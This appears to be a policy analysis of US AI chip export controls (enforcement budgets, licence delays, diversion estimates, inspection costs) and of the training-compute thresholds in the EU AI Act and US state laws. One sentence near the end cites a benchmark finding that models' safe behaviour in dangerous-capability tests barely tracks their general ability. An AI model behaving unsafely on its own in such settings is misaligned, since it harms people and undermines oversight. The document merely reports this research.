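The risk of stockpiling is a weaker reason for withholding early notice of most of the remote access rule. A company cannot store rented computing time, and chips that a data centre imported early would still come under the rule if the data centre later rented too many of them to Chinese companies. Early notice would have mattered more for the five countries, where buyers could have imported chips before the licence requirement began. But BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would replace the AI Diffusion Rule, so buyers there had 18 months to anticipate a replacement.

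Officials also had political reasons to hurry. In Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), published the day BIS released the text, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had used "for years". BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale reads that unusual statement as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. If so, BIS, which has to enforce it, may have had limited influence over its design.

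The strongest defense of the process is that BIS revises its rules in response to comments. It wrote the foundry rule partly because companies had asked for clearer instructions on checking their customers. It has also told GAO it plans periodic updates to keep up with technology and make the rules clearer. But companies bear the burden of a mistake until BIS updates the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comments on the first rule (*SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR*, 2023) three months after the controls began, and BIS published its first replies nine months after that.

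This time, Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Comments close on 19 January 2027. Existing data centers must have their licences by 17 February, so BIS will have 29 days to decide whether to change the threshold before it applies to them.

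## What enforcement and compliance cost, and how well they can be estimated in advance

BIS's estimate of 569 hours for its foundry rule covers only the time companies spend filling in forms. AI chip controls also require government spending on licensing officers and investigators, take up exporters' time, and reduce their sales. The controls become less effective whenever chips reach an excluded buyer undetected. Auditors and researchers have since estimated each of these effects, using very different methods.

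### What BIS spends

GAO reported in June 2025 that BIS's yearly funding grew by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, which roughly doubled the budget, or raised it by 52 percent after inflation. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585, but 104 of the 182 new ones went to an office that protects American communications and computing supply chains, which is separate from export control. The unit that reviews licences and writes rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of licence applications BIS processed each year rose from 24,782 in 2013 to 37,943 in 2023.

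BIS received about $58 million of the increase in fiscal 2022 and 2023, around the time of the first AI chip rules, but spent it mainly on controls against Russia and on the new office. In its 2024 commentary *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, CSIS complained that fewer than 600 employees had to police every dual-use export on a budget of just under $200 million. The complaint about scale is fair, but CSIS did not estimate what adequate enforcement would cost.

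BIS apparently had no such estimate either. It last measured its whole workload in 2016, by listing each activity, how often staff did it and how long it took. The results were supposed to guide budgets through fiscal 2022, but BIS stopped mentioning them in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. In March 2024 BIS wrote a new assessment and told GAO it had used a staffing model, but did not include the model in the material it provided.

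The requests have grown quickly since then. For fiscal 2026 the administration asked for $303 million, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025), and Congress provided $235 million. For fiscal 2027 it asked for $450 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). That would pay for 1,077 positions, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. A draft bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

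Most of the new money BIS requested would go to enforcement. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, asked a House committee to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed abroad would rise from 25 to 65. Kessler said the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but the request would little more than double its staff. The prepared testimony did not estimate how many more diverted chips the extra staff would find.

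Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that 290 agents and 23 support specialists would cost nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per person. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the agents would pay for themselves through fines. BIS penalties came to about $324 million in 2025, but only $16 million in 2024. One company, Cadence Design Systems, accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. Fines are a poor basis for a budget because they vary so much. They also only move money from companies to the government, so they do not show how much security the agents provided.

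The number of funded positions overstates how many people are investigating. GAO found 9 percent of those positions vacant at the end of fiscal 2024. BIS has fewer than 200 special agents, according to an Atlantic article summarized by the partisan site RedState in *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Former officials told The Atlantic that three or four agents at a time had been serving as Commerce Secretary Lutnick's bodyguards. The department acknowledged the temporary assignments and cited threats against him.

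BIS's budget also leaves out the staff at the Defense, Energy and State departments who review licence applications. Energy officials told GAO that they lost time searching several computer systems for documents. Reviewers sometimes recommended denial only to start a dispute procedure that would give them information they lacked, which made exporters wait longer.

### What exporters pay while they wait

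The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal 2023, 60 days in 2024 and 62 in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. These averages are within the legal benchmark of 90 days, but they rose while the number of applications fell, to about 30,500 in 2025. BIS blamed part of the delay on a 43-day government shutdown. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* adds that BIS had lost staff, with turnover of nearly 20 percent.

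Exporters describe much longer waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* presents an early 2026 survey of 31 exporters, 56 percent of whom reported average review times above 180 days. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, published in August 2026, reports that 31 percent of surveyed companies had licences pending for one to two years. Companies with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, and about two-thirds of CSIS's respondents were in the semiconductor industry, so neither survey is a reliable guide to the typical applicant's wait.

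The official average and the surveys can both be right. BIS averages processing times only for applications it has decided, which leaves out those still on hold. Suppose, hypothetically, that BIS decides 90 applications in 40 days each and leaves ten undecided for a year. Its average is 40 days, but the average wait across all 100 is already more than 72 days. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in April 2026 would require regular reports of average and median times.

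The Australian formula, which calculates the cost of delay as interest on the value of the waiting goods, also works here. At 8.5 percent interest, holding a $10 million shipment costs about $88,000 for 38 days and about $419,000 for 180 days. Of the companies that gave CSIS a figure, 76 percent had more than $10 million of exports waiting. Other costs are harder to calculate. More than half of the respondents said they had lost business because of delays, 42 percent had paid to store goods, and 35 percent had paid for lawyers or consultants.

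BIS could have used this formula before each rule, because it knew its usual processing time and could ask companies what they expected to ship. The estimate would have been far too low for the companies that later waited six months. Several of them told CSIS that applications for China seemed stuck at the final stage until BIS's leaders settled their policy. Officials cannot forecast a decision like that from the text of a rule, but they could have published a second estimate that assumed long delays.

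### What an event study can show

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) estimated the $130 billion in lost market value that Heifetz cites. The four economists, two of them at the Federal Reserve, used an event study, which measures how share prices respond to news.

One study measured how the share prices of 156 American suppliers changed after BIS added their Chinese customers to its lists of restricted buyers between 2010 and 2022. It predicted each supplier's share price from how the share had moved with the market from 150 to 50 days before the announcement. Over the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than predicted, which amounts to $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156.

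The method works if the announcement surprised investors and no other news hit the same companies at the same time. The economists found no significant fall in the ten days before the announcements, which suggests that investors were surprised. The size of the fall is less certain. Over a window ending two days after the announcement, the estimate was 2.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.8 percent. For the same suppliers, that interval implies a loss of roughly $80 billion to $200 billion.

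The $130 billion fall in suppliers' market value followed additions to lists of named buyers, so it is not the cost of the AI chip rules, which cover whole countries. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, including of further controls that may never come. The loss to the whole economy may also differ from the loss to suppliers, since a competitor may pick up some of the business.

Company accounts provide a check on the share prices. Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to similar exporters, but their capital spending did not fall significantly. They also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list and did not replace them with American or allied customers within three years. An estimate of suppliers' losses that counted only sales to listed buyers would therefore have been too low. The listed Chinese companies found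 new Chinese suppliers, and their suppliers outside the United States earned more.

Analysts should not add these figures together, because they count some of the same losses. Market value is what investors think a company's future profits are worth, so a fall in it already includes the profits on lost sales and the cost of expected delays. It also includes the losses to savers that Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli studied in *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, since mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares earned lower returns when those shares lost value.

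### Checks in China and Hong Kong

None of these figures includes the damage from chips that reach excluded buyers. Officials can count only the diversions they find, and BIS finds few through its own inspections.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined BIS's post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 642 shipments for a visit between fiscal 2020 and 2024. American companies sent about 9.3 million shipments there in those years, so BIS selected about one in 14,600. Many of the 9.3 million would have been ordinary goods that need no licence, so the ratio makes BIS's coverage look worse than it is.

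BIS followed up poorly even on the shipments it selected. The auditors found 99 cases still open in its tracking system, and in 23 nobody had made the visit. Staff had not closed the other 76 on time, and half of those had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese parties on the watch list that triggers closer screening of later licences. In five, they had not opened an investigative lead as their guidance required. Managers learned of all this from the auditors, because the tracking system could not send reminders. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations.

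A cost estimate that counted only the inspectors' visits would have left out the staff time needed in Washington to read their reports, which are of little use if nobody reads them.

### Seventy inspections a month

Grunewald's proposal for private auditors, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives a testable estimate of the cost of adequate inspection. For every million chips, auditors would need about 70 visits a month and $2.5 million a year to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a given chip's diversion within six months.

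The figure makes sense as repeated random sampling:

*chance of missing a diverted chip for six months = (1 − share of chips checked each month)⁶*

For that chance to be 5 percent, inspectors have to check sites holding about 39 percent of the chips each month. If they make 70 visits a month, each visit has to cover about 5,600 chips on average. That would be the case if a million chips were spread evenly over about 180 data centers.

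At 840 visits a year, $2.5 million comes to about $3,000 a visit, which is more than the Commerce Department's 1998 upper limit of $2,000 in travel costs per computer. The $3,000 figure could easily be too low once auditors' wages and long flights are included. But Grunewald's percentages imply a price of about $50,000 a chip, or $50 billion for a million chips. Even if inspections cost ten times as much as he expects, they would add only 0.05 percent to the price.

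The 95 percent figure is less secure because it averages over all chips, and Grunewald assumes that auditors visit bigger sites more often. Suppose 95 large data centers hold 10,000 chips each and 500 small ones hold 100 each. If auditors make 60 of their 70 monthly visits to the large sites, they have a 95 percent chance overall of detecting a missing chip within six months, but only an 11 percent chance at a small site. Visiting every site at the same 39 percent monthly rate would take about 234 visits a month and cost about $8.4 million a year, which is still tiny compared with the price of the chips.

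The estimate also assumes that every visit reveals a diversion and that every site lets the auditors in. This table shows what happens when those assumptions fail.

| Situation | Chance of detecting a diverted chip within six months |
|---|---|
| Every site admits auditors, and every visit reveals a diversion | 95% |
| A visit reveals a diversion only half the time | 73% |
| Sites with 10% of the chips refuse access, and diverted chips are spread evenly | 86% |
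| Sites with 10% of the chips refuse access, and half of the diverted chips came from them | 48% |

The last row is the most worrying, because a dishonest buyer has the most reason to refuse a check. Officials can act on a refusal, though. When a company does not cooperate or inspectors cannot find the goods, BIS rates the check as "unverified" and can put the company on a public list of unverified buyers. If BIS still cannot complete a check within 60 days, Crosignani and colleagues note, it starts moving the company to the Entity List, where officials usually deny licences. A buyer that refuses can therefore lose its future supply, but this does not bring back the chips already shipped. This threat also depends on staff doing the follow-up that the inspector general's auditors found missing.

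Avellar, writing for the same institute, calls on-site inspections labor-intensive and costly, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Both views can be right, because inspections can cost little relative to the price of a $50,000 chip and still be expensive for a small agency. BIS completed 1,840 checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, covering all kinds of goods, and Grunewald's program would need nearly half that number for every million chips. Avellar thinks even a $450 million budget would not fully close BIS's resource gap.

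### How many chips got through

Researchers outside government have estimated how many chips reached China in violation of export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests*, 2025). *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, gives the most detailed estimate. It converts different chips into the number of H100s with the same computing power. The table shows 90 percent ranges, including one from the newsletter ChinaTalk.

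| Period | Source | Range (H100 equivalents) | Middle estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 13,000 to 599,000 | 103,000 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 64,000 to 419,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 176,000 to 565,000 | 312,000 |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 189,000 to 1.3 million | 480,000 |
| Through 2025 | ChinaTalk | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 452,000 |
| Through 2025 | Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million | 660,000 |

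The ranges overlap, but this is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model.

Epoch AI started with court cases and press investigations, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents were diverted to China. It reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered cases. The scaling affects the estimate most. If 150,000 of the alleged chips really did reach China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, but 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI allowed for any rate between roughly those two, with a middle value of 25 percent, and chose these rates partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

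Epoch AI also made an estimate from press reports on the size of the resale market inside China. That estimate was 230,000 to 2.3 million, compared with 180,000 to 1.6 million from the alleged cases. The published range combines the two. Neither estimate includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even a range this wide can sometimes settle a decision. In the invented chip control example, with the harm put at $50 billion, the licence requirement had to stop 40 percent of shipments to break even. Suppose Chinese companies would have bought three million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025 without any controls. Epoch AI's range would then mean that between 10 and 53 percent got through, so the control stopped at least 47 percent and more than broke even. If they would have bought only two million, up to 80 percent got through, and the control might not have broken even. A better estimate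 of Chinese demand would then be as useful to officials as a better estimate of smuggling, and demand is easier to study because sellers have records of orders.

### Which estimates could have come first

BIS could have estimated its staffing costs before every rule. It already forecasts how many licence applications a rule will produce, because the paperwork estimate requires it. BIS can work out how many officers it needs from that forecast and the hours an officer spends on each application, as in the 2016 workload study. Estimating inspection costs takes a little more information, mainly how many sites hold the chips and what a visit costs. Chip sellers could have supplied much of the site count.

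Officials could also have roughly estimated lost sales. Two months before the first chip rules, Nvidia had given investors a figure for its sales at risk. BIS had been adding Chinese companies to its lists for years, so economists could have run an event study on those earlier cases and found that suppliers lost more than their sales to the listed buyers.

No estimate from 2022 would have predicted the later losses well. Nvidia redesigned its chips and won back some sales until the US government tightened the rules. After the US lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, China itself limited imports of the chip, according to Epoch AI. Nobody can say exactly how much of Nvidia's lost business in China is due to American rules.

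The amount of undetected diversion could be measured only after the controls began, and researchers are still guessing at it because nobody has inspected a random sample of chips. BIS's checks are not a substitute, because its specialists pick the shipments that look most suspicious, and a high violation rate among those is weak evidence about the rest. A random sample could be small. If inspectors chose 300 chips at random from all those exported to a region and found every one in place, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent were missing. At $3,000 a visit, the inspections would cost at most $900,000, provided every site let the inspectors in.

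On 20 November 2026, the Commerce Department's inspector general opened an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced chips, RedState reports. That was four years after the first AI chip controls and one day after the remote access rule took effect.

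## How the existing training-compute thresholds were chosen

Lawmakers had no licensing files like those BIS could have used for its chip controls, but between October 2023 and March 2026 they wrote training-compute thresholds into five sets of rules, three of which survive.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main duty above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26 | Report training runs, security measures and safety tests to the government | Ended in January 2025 |
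| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | 10^26 | Get a licence before exporting the weights of a closed model | Ended in November 2026, never enforced |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10^26 | Report serious incidents and publish safety information | In force since January 2026 |
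| New York's RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | 10^26 | Similar to California's | Takes effect in January 2027 |

### Why 10^26

President Biden's October 2023 executive order set the first of these thresholds at 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the covered training runs as larger than any developers had yet carried out. The government wanted to hear about the next generation of models in advance.

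The White House did not have to assess the 10^26 threshold before setting it, because Executive Order 12866 covers agency rules but not the President's own orders. The 2023 order told the Commerce Secretary to define the technical conditions and update them regularly, and used 10^26 as a placeholder. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The Paperwork Reduction Act required BIS to estimate the reporting burden, but not to justify the threshold. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule.

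BIS used the same number in the AI Diffusion Rule to trigger a much heavier duty, a licence requirement for exporting model weights. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model in its database with an estimate above 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, a month after BIS issued the rule. So the threshold covered no publicly known model in 2023 or when BIS reused it. That kept the immediate cost close to zero but left officials with no real cases on which to test the number.

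### Why 10^25 in the EU

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its provider then has continuing duties to assess and reduce risks. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's 2021 impact assessment could not have tested this number, because the proposal it accompanied had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Council and Parliament added one later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Act's preamble describes cumulative training compute as a relevant measure for identifying high-impact capabilities. When negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the Commission said that the threshold covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

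The Commission was more careful with a lower threshold that it set itself. The Act does not say how much training makes a model general-purpose, so in April 2025 the Commission proposed 10^22 operations as a rough test and took comments for a month. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised this to 10^23. The draft figure was based partly on small models from academic groups and non-profits, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative. It published estimates for eight widely used models, from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 operations, with the arithmetic for each, whereas the Act gives no such list for its 10^25 threshold.

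### What counts towards the EU total

Under the same guidelines, providers can estimate training compute from their hardware or from the model's design, but they must believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. They have to make the estimate before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold.

Providers generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes generating synthetic data, which is training material that a model writes, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count. Providers do not count safety tests, failed experiments, or the original training of a large model that they use to teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation.

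The choice of which compute to count can decide whether the law applies. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company uses 8 × 10^24 operations for its main training run, 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data and 10^24 for fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold, so the company must notify. If the synthetic data were public, the company could leave out the compute used to generate it. The total for the same model would then be 9 × 10^24, and the company would not have to notify.

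The Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the limit is 2 × 10^25. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model in the EU's systemic-risk class drops to a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore bring customers under the law for smaller modifications. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would currently exceed the limit and called the test "primarily forward-looking".

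### Two states settle on one test

California's SB 53 counts fine-tuning and other material modifications towards its 10^26-operation threshold, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law is less clear than the EU guidance about how it treats a small company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's very large model. This ambiguity matters less because the law's additional obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Goodwin, 2025).

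California's legislature had some analysis before it passed SB 53. In the law's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers cite a report on frontier AI policy prepared for the governor and testimony from their own hearings. They also acknowledge that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Brookings presents the law as starting with transparency to build evidence for later rules.

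The RAISE Act that New York Governor Kathy Hochul first signed in December 2025 set a more elaborate threshold, combining 10^26 operations with a training cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). It also covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute, JD Supra reports. Hochul signed on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

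Companies that work in both states gained a simpler rule, and officials gained a test they can check, because accountants audit revenue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures for compute. But New York gave up its distillation test, and the EU guidance has no such test either. Congress had not passed an equivalent law when New York amended its own.

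### Who can change the numbers

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a secondary rule that does not require a new law. Ansari notes that the Act contains no formula for adjusting it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. France had a direct interest, because two models from the French company Mistral fall between 10^25 and 10^26, according to Epoch AI.

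An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act and postponed many of the Act's other duties, but kept the original timetable for the general-purpose AI rules (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

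California's procedure is slower, but it requires officials to address the threshold every year, which the 1998 law on computer exports did not require of the President. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions, Morrison Foerster (2025) reports. The legislature then decides. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking, according to a California Assembly analysis.

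### Was a rough filter good enough?

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that they are crude. Belfield thinks regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover these only after training a model or even releasing it. They know beforehand how much compute they plan to use, so officials can use a threshold to identify which training runs to examine. In 2024 he expected that only a few companies would be capable of the largest training runs, each once or twice a year, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of their development spending. If so, a mistake in the number would do little harm, and a light analysis is enough.

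His prediction about companies has been fairly accurate. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Twelve companies built these models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic built 19 of them. When the Commission began using its enforcement powers, it sent requests for information to more than thirty companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). Only about ten of them, those with the most advanced models, got questions about safety, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

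The number of models has grown much faster. This table combines Epoch AI's list with two forecasts from spring 2025, one by Epoch AI and one in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025).

| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | About 4 | None known |
| Mid-2025 | 33, and up to 22 more | At least 1, probably 2 |
| Start of 2027, forecast | No figure | About 30 (range 10 to 80) |
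| End of 2028, forecast | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |
| 2030, forecast | No figure | About 235 (range 61 to 528) |

The counts are uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI inferred some figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. Both forecasts are probably too low because they use a database that includes only notable models.

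Costs do not rise in proportion to the number of models, because a provider can write one copyright policy for everything it sells and reuse some of its safety measures. But the provider must document each model and keep assessing its risks for as long as the model is in use, and the Commission needs people who can judge the results.

The rough-filter defence therefore works best for a reporting duty at 10^26, such as the one in the 2023 US order. It works less well for the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower and triggers more than a report. Belfield also assumed that the threshold would rise as models grew, so that it would keep catching only a few, but the EU has not raised its threshold.

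The AI Act lets a provider argue that its model is not among the most advanced even though its training compute exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The provider carries the burden of proof and must meet all the duties for models with systemic risk while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Both procedures correct misclassifications, but each takes expert time, and providers will have more reason to contest their classification as the training compute of frontier models rises further above the threshold.

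Negotiators could have foreseen this with very little work. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows by a factor of 4.6 a year, which would give about 4.4 × 10^26 after two years. Grok-3, released almost two years after GPT-4, took an estimated 4.6 × 10^26. Epoch AI published that growth rate in 2025, but even at half the rate, a factor of 2.3 a year, the largest run would have been ten times the EU threshold within two years. A forecast like this would have been a good reason to write a review date into the Act.

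### Numbers in proposed treaties

The thresholds in the laws differ by a factor of ten, and those in proposals for international agreements differ by far more. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give no number. Of the other four, one would ban training above 10^24 operations, one above 10^25 and two above 10^27. Three of these four would also require monitoring or licensing of smaller runs, starting at 10^22 in one proposal and 10^25 in two. A ban at 10^24 would have outlawed every model on Epoch AI's list, while a ban at 10^27 would have allowed every model for which the list gives a compute figure.

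A ban with a lower compute threshold is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can usually spot a data center with 10,000 H100s, but that 100 of these chips fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment. At peak speed, those 100 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about four months. Reaching 10^27 in the same time would take 100,000 chips, which would be difficult to hide, though Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hiding that many.

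## What would have to be measured before setting a compute threshold

Lawmakers chose 10^25 and 10^26 without explaining why danger should begin there. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, found no policy that justified its number over a smaller or larger one. To justify a threshold, regulators would have to measure seven things:

1. how closely training compute tracks dangerous capability
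2. how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls
3. how many developers a threshold covers now, and how many it will cover in two years
4. how large the errors in compute estimates are
5. how much capability developers and users add outside the main training run
6. what compliance costs each developer
7. how much computing capacity regulators can see.

The error in compute estimates comes first below, because most of the other measurements depend on it.

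### Counting the operations

Regulators can estimate the compute used in a training run by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the utilization (the share of peak speed achieved), or by multiplying six by the number of model parameters and the number of training tokens. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. At 40 percent utilization, the run uses about 3.1 × 10^25 operations.

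| Utilization | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 |

An error of ten percentage points in the regulator's guess at utilization makes the compute estimate wrong by about a quarter. This hardly matters at the EU's threshold, because the company would exceed 10^25 at any utilization above 13 percent. If the threshold were 3 × 10^25, the same error could change the regulator's conclusion about whether the law applied.

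The formula based on parameters and tokens provides a check on the estimate based on chip time. For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 13 trillion tokens, it also gives about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the company reports only 10 trillion tokens, the formula gives 2.4 × 10^25. Either the chips ran at about 31 percent of peak speed, or they spent part of the 90 days on other work, and the regulator can ask the company which.

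Outsiders usually lack the inputs needed to calculate a model's training compute. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 operations, it graded nine estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. For many of the less precise estimates, it inferred compute from test scores, a method it also tried on models whose true compute it knew. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, which actually used 10^24. It gave 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, which actually used 7.9 × 10^24, so it would have wrongly put the model above the EU threshold of 10^25. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes the American threshold of 10^26.

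Developers' figures should be much more accurate than outside estimates, although *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies may not track their exact training compute. Hooker complained in 2024 that the laws left the counting rules vague. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled many of those rules for the EU, but regulators still rely on what developers report.

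Ansari considers cloud providers' billing records the most readily available check, since they already show how many chips a customer used and for how long. These records don't cover companies that own their data centers, and a customer can divide its work among providers. The H100 has counters that track its operations, but they were built for debugging, so a determined developer could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop proper on-chip metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough.

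### Whether more compute means more danger

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute thresholds by linking compute to risk. With a fixed model design and training method, more compute predictably reduces a model's errors in predicting its data. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and people can do more harm with a more capable model, or rely on it more heavily and suffer more when it fails. Only the link between compute and error is close to a law, so Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk.

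There is now reasonable data on the link between compute and general capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the paper compares models within three Llama families, whose members share the same recipe and differ mainly in size. Within these families, capability rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Ten times more compute added about 0.39 units on average, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

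That average comes from only 12 models, and the gain ranged from about 0.28 to 0.46 units depending on the family. The scale measures general ability, with many tests of mathematics and reasoning, but does not measure how well a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Regulators could use the same method with tests of those abilities. They would need results for models of many sizes built at about the same time, including models well below the threshold so that they could tell where the danger starts.

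Hooker's best evidence against the link between compute and performance is that small models often beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of its parameters. These comparisons are weaker than they look because training compute also depends on the amount of training data. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations to train, while one with 176 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10^23. Better data and training methods also explain part of the performance gap, and a threshold that counts only operations misses these factors.

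Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out how a model tends to behave. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability, as ranked by users, and how safely they behaved in tests involving dangerous capabilities. Compute may therefore help predict what someone could do by misusing a model, but it is probably a poor predictor of what the model would do by itself.

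### How a threshold drifts

Developers keep finding better data and methods, so they need less compute each year to reach the same capability. Researchers usually measure this by picking a capability level, listing each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and calculating how quickly the compute fell. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* did this for many levels and got the figure in its title by weighting the levels subjectively. The median across levels was a 16-fold fall per year. Each level has only a handful of models, so the results can be absurd. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* mentions one trend line that implied a 30,000-fold fall in a year.

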